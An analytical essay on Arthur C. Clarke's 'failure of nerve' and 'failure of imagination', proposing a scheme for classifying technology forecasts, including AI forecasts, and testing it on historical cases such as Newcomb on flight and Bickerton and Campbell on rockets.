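# Failures of Nerve and Failures of Imagination: Arthur C. Clarke's Two Errors of Prophecy, Tested on Forecasts about AI

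## Clarke's two kinds of failed prophecy and his law about elderly scientists

Arthur C. Clarke (1917–2008), a British writer of science fiction and popular science, published a short theory in 1962 of why experts get technology wrong. He divided their mistakes into two classes. In a failure of nerve, a forecaster has all the relevant facts but denies what follows from them. In a failure of imagination, a forecaster reasons correctly from current science but rules something out without considering that a future discovery might make it possible. Clarke added a half-joking rule, now usually called his first law, that a distinguished but elderly scientist who declares something impossible is very probably wrong.

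Clarke had aeroplanes, rockets and atomic energy in mind. Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) now attract the same confident denials, along with many confident promises. Anyone judging these forecasts would want to know whether Clarke's two categories describe real mistakes, and whether knowing about them improves forecasts. Both questions depend on exactly what he claimed, which is more complicated than the two labels suggest.

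### Clarke and *Profiles of the Future*

Clarke already had some standing as a prophet when he wrote about the failures of others. In 1945, while serving as a radar instructor in the Royal Air Force, he proposed a synchronous communications satellite, one that orbits at the rate the Earth turns and so stays above the same spot. Engineers had one working less than twenty years later, according to a 1968 profile in Time. Clarke went on to earn a degree in physics and mathematics and then became a full-time writer. The Clarke Foundation's *Arthur C Clarke* credits him with more than 70 books. The public knew him best for *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the film he wrote with Stanley Kubrick.

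*Profiles of the Future: An Inquiry into the Limits of the Possible* collects essays that Clarke began in 1958, according to the Foundation. Most had already appeared in magazines, and Kirkus Reviews listed *Holiday*, *Horizon* and *Playboy* in its June 1962 review. Clarke wanted to define the boundaries within which any future must lie, not to describe the future itself. He wrote almost entirely about technology because he believed that scientific extrapolation follows some general laws and that politics and economics do not.

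Clarke also declined to give dates. He wrote in the introduction that his concern was "with what, not with when" (1999 edition, quoted in Arsov 2025, *Quotes*). For his purposes it made no difference whether a thing took ten years or ten thousand. He did not hold to this very strictly, since *Time* took predictions of artificial life by 2060 and immortality by 2090 from the same book. But he based his two classes of error on claims that something could not be done, whereas most of what people want to know about AI involves a date.

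Michael Crichton, later a famous novelist, reviewed Clarke's book for Harvard's student newspaper in 1963. In the review, *The Shape of the Future*, he wrote that most recent predictions looked "unaccountably timid" in retrospect and that Clarke had taken care to avoid that fault.

### The failure of nerve

In the first chapter, Clarke says a forecaster commits a failure of nerve when, "even given all the relevant facts", he "cannot see that they point to an inescapable conclusion". Clarke thought this error more common than the failure of imagination. His best-known example is the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued that practical flight was out of reach at about the time the Wright brothers were achieving it. According to Clarke, the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print by then.

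According to Clarke, competent people make this mistake because they start from the idea that the thing is impossible and only then do the calculation. The mathematics may be flawless, but the error is already in the assumptions. An impressive page of equations then hides it, especially from lay readers, who hold mathematics in almost superstitious awe. Clarke complains that the people who make this mistake go on making it.

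"Cannot see" describes a fault of reasoning. Yet at the start of the next chapter, Clarke calls the same failures "not so much intellectual as moral". He says the critics of space flight lacked the courage of their own scientific convictions, and he calls this a kind of cowardice that everyone shows at some time. He says Newcomb lacked the courage to face the facts, but also that he did not understand the principles of aerodynamics, which is a lack of knowledge rather than courage. So the name "failure of nerve" carries a judgement of character that the definition does not require. One can accept the definition (the facts were sufficient and the forecaster denied the conclusion) without judging motive. That seems safer, since anyone can look up what was in print on a given date, while a forecaster's courage is hard to verify.

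Clarke's remedy is "to follow all technical extrapolations to their logical conclusion", which means working out what known facts imply. He pairs it with a much stronger principle, that people will achieve in practice anything theoretically possible, whatever the technical difficulties, if they want it badly enough. This principle also makes a claim about human will and money, and its last condition protects it from refutation, because if a feasible machine stays unbuilt for a century, one can always say that nobody wanted it enough. Crichton thought a similar principle was a proven axiom of science, and offered as evidence how often two people make the same discovery independently, as with Neptune and the theory of evolution. That is decent evidence that discoveries come once the groundwork for them exists, but weaker evidence that the discoveries people need always come.

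### The failure of imagination

Clarke warned at the end of the nerve chapter that logic alone would not be enough. The second kind of failure is "less blameworthy, and more interesting", and it can happen to a forecaster who has gathered all the available facts and reasoned about them correctly. It happens when "the really vital facts are still undiscovered" and the forecaster does not admit they might exist. The missing facts are bad luck, and he is at fault only for not admitting the possibility.

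In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that nobody could ever learn the chemistry of the stars. Clarke excuses him for not having imagined the spectroscope, because breakthroughs, he says, by their nature cannot be anticipated. Comte's mistake was to rule it out forever. He would have been right if he had written that no method then available could do it.

An invented case in the chapter shows the mechanism better than the historical ones do. Clarke asks the reader to picture a physicist of about 1890 who hears that two pieces of uranium 235 do nothing when held apart, but release as much energy as ten thousand tons of coal when brought suddenly together. The physicist calls this magic because energy must come from a definite source, such as a chemical reaction, a battery, a coiled spring or a flywheel, and none is present. The figure is also more than a million times what the most powerful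 chemical reaction could give. His reasoning is sound given the sources he knows, but they don't include nuclear fission, which was discovered only at the end of the 1930s. Forecasters can also accept a goal and be wrong about the means. Clarke adds that, right up to 1940, most people who had come to accept that atomic energy existed would have laughed at this way of getting it, because they pictured large electrical machines doing the job.

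Clarke's remedy is an open mind, though he adds that a completely open mind would be an empty one. For practice, he recommends imagining oneself in 1900 and asking how much of today's technology would have been "not merely incredible, but incomprehensible" to the best scientists of the time. To distinguish the two, he imagines showing modern inventions to Archimedes, Leonardo, Galileo and Benjamin Franklin. A diesel engine or a helicopter would astonish them with its workmanship, but all four would understand how it works. They would not understand a television set, a computer or a nuclear reactor, because they had no concepts for electron beams or atomic fission. Complexity is not the main obstacle, since an early atomic bomb is simple in principle. Clarke then lists things that nobody foresaw, including X-rays, nuclear energy, quantum mechanics and transistors. A second list contains ideas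 that people had entertained for centuries, such as flying machines, spaceships, artificial life, immortality and telepathy, and he leaves open which of the unachieved ones are impossible.

People can learn humility from the exercise, but not which surprise to expect. Because they know only that some large surprise is likely, they have the same reason to doubt every claim that something is impossible, including the correct ones. Clarke half concedes this, since he thought that accurate long-range prediction is probably always closer to an act of faith than to an act of logic. This makes his two remedies quite different. One is to trust the known facts further than is comfortable, and the other is to remember that those facts may not settle the matter.

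### Clarke's Law

Clarke wrote, "When a distinguished but elderly scientist states that something is possible ..."

The law appears in the imagination chapter, straight after a passage on Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who did most to reveal the structure of the atom and who made fun of the idea of atomic power. Clarke concluded that the acknowledged master of a field is not the most reliable guide to its future, because "too great a burden of knowledge can clog the wheels of imagination". He therefore blamed expertise, and treated age mostly as a joke. "Elderly", he explained, means over thirty in physics, mathematics and astronautics, while in other disciplines senile decay sometimes holds off until the forties, and scientists past fifty are good for nothing but board meetings. Clarke was 44 when the book came out and specialised in astronautics, so he was elderly by his own definition.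 His explanation does not depend on whether forecasts really get worse with age, which is an empirical question.

The two halves of the law differ for a reason unrelated to age. A scientist is right that something is possible if they can see one way to do it, but right that it is impossible only if every way fails, including those that depend on facts nobody has discovered yet. An expert can vouch for the first kind of claim but is poorly placed to vouch for the second, as is everyone else, so it is unclear how much the law depends on the scientist being "distinguished but elderly."

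Clarke did offer evidence for his law. Jeremy Bernstein, profiling him for the *New Yorker* in August 1969, reported that Clarke had confirmed it by counting the elderly and distinguished astronomers who before the war had "proved" space flight impossible. Sweeney (2018) reprints the passage in *August 9th 1969*. The evidence is thin because Clarke counted only failures, and not the times eminent scientists said "impossible" and were right, as they have been about perpetual motion. The cases also belong in a different chapter from the law. By Clarke's own account, the equations of space travel had been available for years when those astronomers scoffed, so their errors were failures of nerve, and an explanation in terms of clogged imagination does not obviously apply to them.

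The laws were numbered later, which causes some confusion. According to the SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke's Laws*, the 1962 book contained just one, called "Clarke's Law". The same chapter also said that the only way to discover the limits of the possible is to go a little way past them into the impossible, and the French translation made this a second law. The third, "Any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic", first appeared in a letter to *Science* on 19 January 1968, a date that Shapiro (2009), in *Clarke's Laws (UNCLASSIFIED)*, confirms from the *Yale Book of Quotations*. Time printed all three together that July. Clarke's 1973 revision of the book included all three, with his remark that he would stop there because three laws had been enough for Newton. In the 1999 text as Arsov transcribes it, the foreword gives the first law with "(s)he" for "he", and the chapter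 calls the same law "Clarke's Third Law".

Isaac Asimov, who like Clarke wrote both novels and popular science, accepted the law but added an exception in his February 1977 column for *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction*. Under Asimov's Corollary, when "the lay public rallies round an idea" that distinguished but elderly scientists denounce, and supports it "with great fervour and emotion", the scientists are "after all, probably right". *Asimov's Corollary* (2025), a physicist's blog post that quotes the essay at length, gives his reasons. People believe what comforts them, a shared wish to believe creates social pressure that is hard to resist, and few people are trained in what counts as evidence.

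The corollary is sensible about pseudoscience, which was Asimov's target. Combined with the law, though, it awkwardly implies that an eminent old scientist who says some AI system can never exist is very probably wrong if the public is indifferent and probably right if the public is excited, even though the machine is the same in both cases. We can learn something from popular fervour about why the believers believe, but little about what the scientist has overlooked.

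### A second meaning of "failure of imagination"

Clarke did not keep to his own definition. In a talk that Caltech's magazine printed around 1970 (he says Early Bird, a satellite launched in April 1965, is five years old), he told the story of a British parliamentary commission on Edison's electric light. One witness, the chief engineer of the Post Office, was asked whether the telephone might have any use in England. He answered that the Americans needed it but the British did not, because they had plenty of messenger boys. "Now, this is what I call a 'failure of imagination,'" Clarke commented. The engineer saw the telephone as a substitute for messenger boys and could not picture it transforming business and social life. Clarke also cited people who thought the motor car would never matter much because there were no roads outside the cities.

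Neither story involves an undiscovered fact. The telephone already worked, and the engineer did not deny it, but he failed to foresee what people would do with it. The first sense of the phrase concerns whether a thing can exist, and this one concerns how much it will matter once it does, so a forecaster could avoid the first failure and still commit the second. In a related passage of the book, Sir William Preece, the Post Office's engineer-in-chief, ridicules the electric light, and Clarke classes his remark as a failure of nerve.

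Forecasts can also be too bold because they misjudge how people will use an invention. In *Profiles of the Future*, Clarke predicted that most large cities would carry live television from the 1964 Tokyo Olympics by satellite. The satellite went up in time and the pictures were superb, but much of the United States never saw them live because they arrived at an awkward hour and the networks did not want to disturb their schedules and advertising. Crichton had raised this objection in his review the year before, asking who in New York would stay up until three in the morning to watch an event held at noon in Japan.

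Clarke's two classes both describe people who expected too little, so they don't cover forecasts that expected too much. He did acknowledge that error, but he thought too much imagination "much rarer than too little". Bernstein records another of his principles, that prophets tend to be optimistic in the short range and pessimistic in the long. In the 1940s Clarke himself thought communications satellites were half a century away or more. With thinking machines he expected too much. In the Caltech talk he said two developments would make any discussion of the future meaningless: contact with intelligent extraterrestrials and the building of ultra-intelligent machines. He expected the machines "probably" by 2001.

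Forecasters now call a development on this scale transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition depends on the size of the change, so a system could qualify without resembling a human mind, and a highly intelligent system that left ordinary life unchanged would not qualify.

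## How to tell the two failures apart and what a useful sorting must do

Clarke sorted his own examples but left no rule for sorting others, so later readers have supplied their own. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, borrow both labels to discuss harms that AI researchers fail to foresee. They define failure of nerve as an inability to imagine entirely new possibilities, and failure of imagination as too simple a picture of a complicated future. Clarke would have called the first a failure of imagination. Someone sorting forecasts by their definitions would probably call Comte's remark about the stars a failure of nerve. Their definitions also affect their conclusions. They judged that failure of nerve had become less of a worry, because AI's popularity had taught researchers to see almost every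 problem as open to some AI solution.

There seems to be no published study in which several people sorted predictions into Clarke's two classes and compared the results. Anyone running one would first have to write down a sorting procedure.

### From a statement to a class

The coder starts by recording the forecaster's exact words and their date, and deciding what would count as the forecast coming true. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, show how much work this takes. They collected predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, threw out statements as loose as "growing role of information", and reduced the rest to 81 short sentences. They had to decide whether a prediction referred to a component, a complete system, or an ability that soldiers would gain from it, and settled on a complete system that had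 passed its tests, whether or not any army had used it in war. Ten experts then judged the statements independently and could give partial credit. They had to fill in details that the original forecasters had left out, and Kott and Perconti concede that the experts may have done so differently.

One of their steps would be a mistake here. Where a source said a technology might be available by 2020 if research went well, they rewrote this to say that it would be available by 2020. That suited a study of accuracy, but it erases the difference between "possible" and "will happen", and Clarke's Law depends on that difference. Coders who want to test the law should keep the caveats.

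A useful sorting must also separate types of claim. Suppose four critics in 1990 all say computers won't translate novels. Ann thinks no machine ever could, and Ben thinks programs built from hand-written grammar rules can't. Both make impossibility claims, Ann about the task itself and Ben about one method. Carla thinks it won't happen before 2050, which is a timing claim. Dev thinks it could happen but no publisher would pay for it, which is a claim about what is worth doing. If a program that had learned from examples translated novels well in 2025, it would refute Ann and Carla but not Ben, and it would refute Dev only if publishers bought it.

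Real disputes about AI contain the same mixture. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) examined the argument over whether artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches or surpasses people across many tasks) will transform society. They trace much of it to three questions that technical knowledge does not settle: whether intelligence without biology is possible, what period a prediction should cover, and how technology develops over the long run. Two sceptics can therefore reach the same conclusion when one claims that AGI is impossible and the other claims only that it is far off.

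Clarke's classes cover only denials that events refuted, so a usable scheme needs places for other outcomes.

| What the forecaster claimed | What happened | Class |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot be done | Someone did it with knowledge already in print at the time of the claim | Failure of nerve |
| It cannot be done | Someone did it with a fact or method found later | Failure of imagination |
| It cannot be done | A proof or a well-tested law rules it out | Correct impossibility claim |
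| It will happen at, or not before, a given date | It happened well outside that range | Right answer, wrong date |
| It will happen, or will matter a great deal | Much less happened | Over-optimism |
| Something that would fit almost any outcome | – | Too vague to score |

A claim that something can never be done doesn't belong in the "correct" row just because nobody has done it yet. Even a century without success proves little, because the claim also covers designs that nobody has yet imagined, as *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) notes in a passage on Clarke. The claim that perpetual motion is impossible does belong there, because a general law rules out every design. Most other claims of impossibility that haven't been disproved are still open.

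The same paper gives examples of over-optimism, including moon bases, commercial hydrogen cars and self-driving cars, which people promised in 1958 and again in 2016. A forecast's class can depend on when it is scored. Driverless taxis have since begun carrying paying passengers in several American cities, so someone scoring the forecasts today might move some of the 2016 promises to "right answer, wrong date".

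That class needs a stated margin. Kott and Perconti describe an earlier study by Fye and colleagues that counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30% of the forecast's length of the predicted year, early or late. A forecast made in 2000 for 2020 would pass if the event came between 2014 and 2026. The coder should also record whether a miss was over-pessimistic (forecasting less, or later, than what happened) or over-optimistic (forecasting more, or sooner).

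Even a dated forecast can be too vague to classify. The historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction and predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Now that the date has passed, one coder might record over-optimism, while another might say that no observation could ever have matched an infinite rate of progress.

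### The knowledge test

For a denial that events refuted, the coder applies the knowledge test by asking whether everything needed to reach the right answer had been published when the forecast was made. If it had, the error is a failure of nerve, and if not, a failure of imagination. The coder then names what was missing. The error is one of imagination if the forecaster lacked a fact, such as the fission of uranium, or a method, meaning a way of using or explaining known facts that nobody had thought of. If only engineering or money was missing, the published facts already pointed to the right answer, and a forecaster who said "never" failed in nerve.

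Charles Babbage's analytical engine, a mechanical computer he worked on for decades and never finished, is a case that coders could classify either way. Clarke blames the failure on the machining of the time, which could not produce precise enough cogs and gears. A dozen years after Babbage died in 1871, his biographer wrote that the engine "doubtless will forever remain, a theoretical possibility". Babbage had already worked out the principles and only the engineering was missing, so the biographer's error was a failure of nerve. But computers became practical through electronics, which the biographer could not have known about. A coder who takes the right answer to be "someone could build Babbage's engine" will choose nerve, and one who takes it to be "machines will do the world's calculations" will choose imagination. Coders therefore have to write down the right answer as carefully as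 the mistaken forecast.

The word "known" causes more trouble because it can mean published somewhere, known to the particular speaker, or derivable from published work by a sufficiently clever person. Clarke mixes the first two meanings. His evidence against Newcomb is that George Cayley, John Stringfellow and Octave Chanute had already published the facts, but his charge of cowardice assumes that Newcomb had read their work, and if he hadn't, his fault was poor reading.

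Published records usually show which facts were in print when a forecast was made. Judging by those facts alone may be unfair to a forecaster who worked far from the relevant field and too lenient on one who had seen unpublished results. The second problem matters for AI, since companies hold findings that outsiders have not seen. What a forecaster privately knew is much harder to establish, and what a genius could have derived is almost impossible to establish, because people who know the outcome tend to think they could have predicted it (hindsight bias). If facts that could have been derived count as known, nearly every error becomes a failure of nerve. Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power is the most common borderline case.

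It is sensible to classify each failure by what was in print and to record separately what the speaker probably knew, which matters only for assigning blame.

### Popper on predicting discoveries

The philosopher Karl Popper, in *The Poverty of Historicism*, gave a general reason for excusing people who miss discoveries. He was arguing against historicism, the view, held by Marx, that history follows laws from which one can predict its course. Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, so historicism fails and there can be no theoretical history modeled on physics.

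The argument depends mostly on the premise that the growth of knowledge is unpredictable. Popper found this convincing in itself, since "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, notes that Popper did not consider this a proof and offered a formal one elsewhere, which he admitted was complicated. McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from population growth and limited resources but could not have foreseen how much people would learn about producing food.

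The argument has limits, some of which Popper stated. He allowed conditional predictions, such as an economist's that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. It also seems possible to predict that a discovery will come without predicting what it will be. For example, a hospital running a drug trial expects to know next year whether the drug works. And if knowledge strongly influences history but does not fully determine it, some parts of the future may depend on it very little.

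Popper's premise supports Clarke's verdict on Comte, because "never" predicts that no future discovery will help, and anyone who accepts the premise has no scientific ground for such a prediction. The same objection applies to a confident promise that AGI will arrive by a certain year thanks to a breakthrough nobody has made, since that promise also claims to know in advance how knowledge will grow.

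### Stanford on ideas nobody has had

Popper's argument concerns what people will learn later, while the philosopher of science Kyle Stanford is concerned with what they could have thought of already. He set out this problem of "unconceived alternatives" in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp* and summarises it in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. In his view, scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of when the evidence they had supported about as well a quite different theory they had not conceived of. He cites the succession of theories of mechanics from Aristotle through Descartes and Newton to the present. He infers that we are probably in the same position now, but concedes that history can offer only fallible evidence for this.

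One of his cases is Darwin's 1868 proposal that every part of the body produces tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive cells and carry traits to the offspring. In 1875 Francis Galton suggested instead that hereditary material passes from parent to child without drawing on the rest of the body, so that the two resemble each other because of a common cause. Sample (2015), in *Stanford's Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations*, reports Stanford's finding that Darwin showed no sign of having considered and rejected this idea, though it seemed able to explain the same facts.

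Such cases fit neither of Clarke's definitions. The vital facts were available, which rules out a failure of imagination, and nobody had a failure of nerve by refusing to follow those facts to a conclusion, because the conclusion hadn't occurred to them. This is the reason to list a missing method separately from a missing fact, and I expect coders to disagree here more than anywhere else.

Stanford's critics dispute how often this happens. P. D. Magnus objected that the move away from Newton's physics depended on new findings as well as old data, so Newton and Einstein were not on an equal footing. If he is right, some apparent cases of a missing idea are cases of a missing fact, which is Clarke's original category. Juha Saatsi asked why it should matter whether an alternative was available to one historical figure rather than to the whole community. The knowledge test raises much the same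 difficulty, because it requires deciding whose knowledge counts. Philip Kitcher answered such worries with "give us a rival explanation", and then scientists will consider whether it is serious. That is a reasonable way to hold a theory, which one can drop when a rival turns up, but a poor defence of "never", because "never" denies in advance that a rival will turn up.

To work out what this implies for blame, Sample borrows from the philosopher Richard Feldman the idea of a "role ought", a duty that comes with a position even if the person in it can't always fulfil it. A physician ought to weigh every possible treatment, though long hours may prevent it. Sample suggests that scientists likewise ought not to accept a theory merely because it has outlasted the few rivals they had time to conceive. By that standard, one could fault Comte in his role as a spokesman on the limits of science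 but excuse him personally because he had no spectroscope. Forecasters can't be obliged to imagine what nobody has imagined, so a milder duty seems enough for them, which is to add "by any method now known" when they call something impossible.

### Three criteria of usefulness

**Coders agree.** Here is an invented example. Two coders each sort 20 refuted denials into nerve and imagination.

| | Coder B: nerve | Coder B: imagination | Total |
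|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: nerve | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Coder A: imagination | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 20 |

The two coders agree on 14 of the 20 statements, or 70%. But each chose nerve 60% of the time, and two people choosing at random at that rate would agree on 52% of cases (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 on nerve plus 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 on imagination). Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the coders reached: (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Twenty statements are also too few to rule out chance at the usual 95% level, because the approximate standard error is about 0.21, which puts 0.38 less than two standard errors above zero. If a written rule about the word "known" settled four of the six disputes, two as nerve and two as imagination, kappa would rise to about 0.79.

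Coders could also agree for a bad reason, such as a shared liking for long arguments. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared people's ratings of forecasters' written explanations with the accuracy of the forecasts. The correlation was only 0.07 for single forecasts. The average rating correlated at 0.62 with the square root of the explanation's word count, although length was essentially unrelated to forecast accuracy.

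**A useful sorting must let someone assign the class before the outcome is known.** The knowledge test fails this requirement as it stands, because nobody can tell whether everything needed for the right answer is in print without knowing the right answer. But someone classifying a forecast whose outcome is still unknown can ask what its argument rests on. If the forecaster cites a law that covers every possible design, the classifier can check now whether the law applies. If the forecaster says only that nobody knows how to do it, a new fact or method could overturn the claim.

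Karvetski and colleagues found some evidence that written reasoning can help predict a forecast's accuracy before the outcome is known. They defined sixty patterns of reasoning, including "Inevitable or Impossible", and used a large language model (an AI system trained to predict text) to score over 55,000 explanations for them. A combined score correlated with accuracy at 0.19 for single forecasts and 0.51 for forecasters over a season. The correlations were 0.16 and 0.46 on a separate set collected after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised the outcomes. Nobody has shown that Clarke's two classes also help predict accuracy.

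**Clarke's two classes of failure call for different remedies in practice.** A forecaster can avoid a failure of nerve by finishing the calculation. A forecaster at risk of a failure of imagination has nothing further to calculate, and can only weaken the wording and leave some probability for routes that nobody has thought of. If both remedies amounted to "be less sure that it's impossible", one class would be enough. That advice is also dangerous to a forecaster whose real fault is over-optimism, who would become more wrong by following it.

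## Clarke's own cases checked against the record

Clarke's own examples are a fair first test of the sorting procedure because he thought their classes were obvious. Of the six below, he classed four as failures of nerve: Simon Newcomb on flight, A. W. Bickerton and J. W. Campbell on rockets to the Moon, and Vannevar Bush on long-range missiles. He classed Auguste Comte on the stars and Ernest Rutherford on atomic energy as failures of imagination. Most of them belong in the class he chose, but seldom for quite the reason he gave.

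### Newcomb on flying machines

Newcomb wrote about flying machines at least twice. In *Is the Airship Coming?*, Newcomb (1901) declined to give a plain no because he expected people to remind him of philosophers who had wrongly called things impossible. But he concluded that a machine able to carry one man would need "some new metal or some new force". Without one, he thought, the first successful flyer would be made by a watchmaker and would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

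Two years later Newcomb was less careful. Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) dates his essay "The Outlook for the Flying Machine" to 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew. In the version he reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), he wrote that "no possible combination of known substances", machines and forces could carry men long distances through the air. He thought this had been demonstrated as completely as any physical fact could be.

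The word "known" makes this a claim about a method. Newcomb asked for "a great discovery, not a great invention", such as a way of reversing gravity or a substance a hundred times as strong as steel. He also mentioned a newly found substance, evidently radium, and said a few specks of it held enough power to start a railway train. After that, he said, only a bold prophet would set limits to discovery. Clarke was right that one can't accuse Newcomb of lacking imagination.

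Newcomb's main argument was a law of scale. If an inventor doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight increases eight times but its wing area only four times, so the larger machine is less able to carry itself. The law is true, but it covers only machines built to the same model. Alexander Graham Bell had already pointed out that a designer could change the model in a way that amounted to adding more small machines. Newcomb agreed, but asked how anyone would combine their forces. The Wrights gave a modest answer by stacking two wings and bracing them with wire.

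Newcomb's second argument was about landing. He imagined a wing ten feet square, which would have to move at a few hundred feet per second to hold up a man, and asked how the pilot could stop. But lift grows with wing area and with the square of speed, so a larger wing at a steeper angle can fly much more slowly. The Wrights' machine had about five times that area and flew at roughly 45 feet per second. Newcomb saw that a pilot could slow down by tilting the wing further, but objected that this increased the resistance. Pilots land aeroplanes in more or less this way, tilting the wing further just above the ground.

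Some of the contrary evidence was already public. The engineer Octave Chanute had put men in full-sized gliders in the 1890s, and his *Chanute Experiments* mentions the movements they had to make on landing. Samuel Langley's unmanned steam-driven models, which weighed about 25 pounds, flew more than half a mile in 1896, five years before Newcomb wrote about the watchmaker and the insect. Langley claimed to have demonstrated "the practicability of mechanical flight" in a passage reprinted in Library of America's *Into the Blue* (2013).

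So this is a failure of nerve by the knowledge test. The Wrights built their machine from wood, cloth, wire and a petrol engine, exactly the sort of known things Newcomb said nobody could combine. Their way of keeping it balanced, by twisting its wings and working a rudder, may have been unpublished, but I don't think this rescues Newcomb, since his argument didn't depend on balance.

Newcomb's essay fits Clarke's first explanation, ignorance of aerodynamics, much better than his second, lack of courage. Newcomb openly addressed Bell's objection and wrote that the difficulties "may prove insurmountable" before he declared the demonstration complete, which looks more like overreach than fear. His later retreat is less to his credit. According to Clarke, when Newcomb heard that the Wrights had flown, he conceded that flying machines might be marginally possible but said they could never carry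 a passenger as well as a pilot. Within eight years of the Wrights' first flight, a pilot named Atwood had flown from St. Louis to New York, and Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted Newcomb's "no possible combination" sentence against him.

Another astronomer, William Pickering, repeated the mistake after aeroplanes had flown. He reasoned that if an aeroplane needed 30 horsepower to fly at 40 miles an hour, it would need 470 horsepower to fly at 100, since power rises with the cube of speed. His arithmetic is right (30 × 2.5³ is about 469), but he assumed that the faster machine would have the same shape as the slow one and that nobody would build an engine that powerful.

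### Bickerton's sum

In 1926 Bickerton attacked the "foolish idea of shooting at the moon". To escape the Earth, he said, a projectile needs a speed of 7 miles a second. At that speed each gram carries 15,180 calories of energy, while a gram of nitroglycerine, which he called the most violent explosive, yields fewer than 1,500. He concluded that the proposal was "basically impossible", because an explosive with only a tenth of the energy needed to lift itself could not lift anything else.

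The arithmetic is correct. Seven miles a second is about 11.3 km/s, half the square of that is roughly 63,500 joules per gram, and dividing by 4.18 gives about 15,180 calories. His mistake was to require every gram of explosive to reach escape speed. The fuel can burn near the ground and stay there, as long as it transfers its energy to the payload. Nitroglycerine has a tenth of the required energy per gram, so each pound that escapes needs at least ten pounds of it. A real rocket needs more because the exhaust carries off some of the energy. Even if all the heat went into driving the exhaust, a nitroglycerine rocket would need about 23 pounds per pound of payload, which is a lot but not impossible.

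"Shooting" might mean firing a cannon, as in Jules Verne's novel, in which case Clarke wrongly accused Bickerton of denying something he wasn't discussing. A gun does have a fatal flaw, because the powder gases can't push a shell faster than they can expand. But Bickerton's calculation leaves that out, and his objection fails for a gun too, since the charge stays behind in the barrel.

Engineers in the field drew the distinction between a gun and a rocket that Bickerton missed. Daniel's *By Rocket to the Moon* reported an interview in which Robert Esnault-Pelterie, the French inventor of the aeroplane joystick, ruled out a gun but said a rocket was different because it grew lighter as its fuel burned. The idea was not obscure in 1926. Robert Goddard, the American rocket pioneer, had answered his critics in *Scientific American* five years earlier with *That Moon Rocket Proposition* (1921).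 Evening Post's *Trip to the Moon* (1926), a New Zealand item copied from the *Observer* in London, where Bickerton was living, said a rocket might in theory reach the moon. Bickerton could not have known that Goddard had flown the first liquid-fuelled rocket that March, because Goddard did not announce it for a decade, as Air & Space Magazine's *The Misunderstood Professor* notes. But the flight reached only 41 feet, and the refutation of Bickerton's argument didn't depend on it.

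This is a clear failure of nerve, but Bickerton is an unusual example of a distinguished scientist. *Bickerton, Alexander William* (Parton, 1993) describes him as a founding professor of chemistry in New Zealand who taught Rutherford, lost his post in 1902, and spent his later years trying to persuade England's scientists of a theory of colliding stars, which they rejected. He was 84 in 1926. He had also seen rockets, because he had founded a commune where some members ran a fireworks factory.

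### Campbell and the rocket equation

Campbell, a Canadian astronomer, calculated in 1941 that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off to carry one pound to the Moon and back. Clarke said the right figure was very roughly one ton with the technology of about 1960. He called Campbell's mathematics impeccable and blamed the error on his assumptions.

A rocket of mass *m* that throws a small mass *dm* out of its tail at speed *u* gains a speed of *u* × *dm*/*m*. The gain from each pound of fuel is small at first, when the rocket is heavy, and large at the end. Adding up all the gains as the mass falls from its starting value to its final value gives the rocket equation:

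mass ratio = starting mass / final mass = exp(speed change / exhaust speed)

For escape from the Earth, which takes 11.2 km/s, and ignoring air and gravity during the climb, it gives these values:

| Exhaust speed | Typical propellant | Mass ratio | Fuel as share of take-off weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 km/s | Solid fuel | 88 | 98.9% |
| 3.0 km/s | Kerosene and liquid oxygen | 42 | 97.6% |
| 4.4 km/s | Liquid hydrogen and oxygen | 13 | 92.2% |

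Nobody can build one tank that holds 42 times its own weight, along with the engines and a payload. Stacking rockets and dropping each one when it is empty solves this because the ratios multiply, so two stages of about 6.5 each make 42. Harper (1946), in *Dawn of the Space Age*, proposed mounting a two-ton rocket on a larger one that performed like the German V-2, and said the larger one needed no new manufacturing process or stronger fuel. Time's *Interplanetary Travel* reported a calculation from the same period that sending a 100-ton ship into space would take nearly 8,000 tons of gasoline and liquid oxygen. That is a ratio of about 81, close to the ratio in the first row of the table.

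Clarke objected that Campbell had assumed a wasteful path and an acceleration so slow that the rocket would burn most of its fuel fighting gravity at low altitude. Clarke compared this to measuring a car's performance with the brakes on.

If the engine's thrust is only twice the rocket's weight, half of it goes to holding the rocket up. If gravity stayed constant, the rocket would need enough propellant for 22.4 km/s to gain 11.2 km/s. Doubling the speed requirement squares the mass ratio, so at an exhaust speed of 3 km/s the ratio would rise from 42 to about 1,750. The true penalty is smaller because gravity weakens with height.

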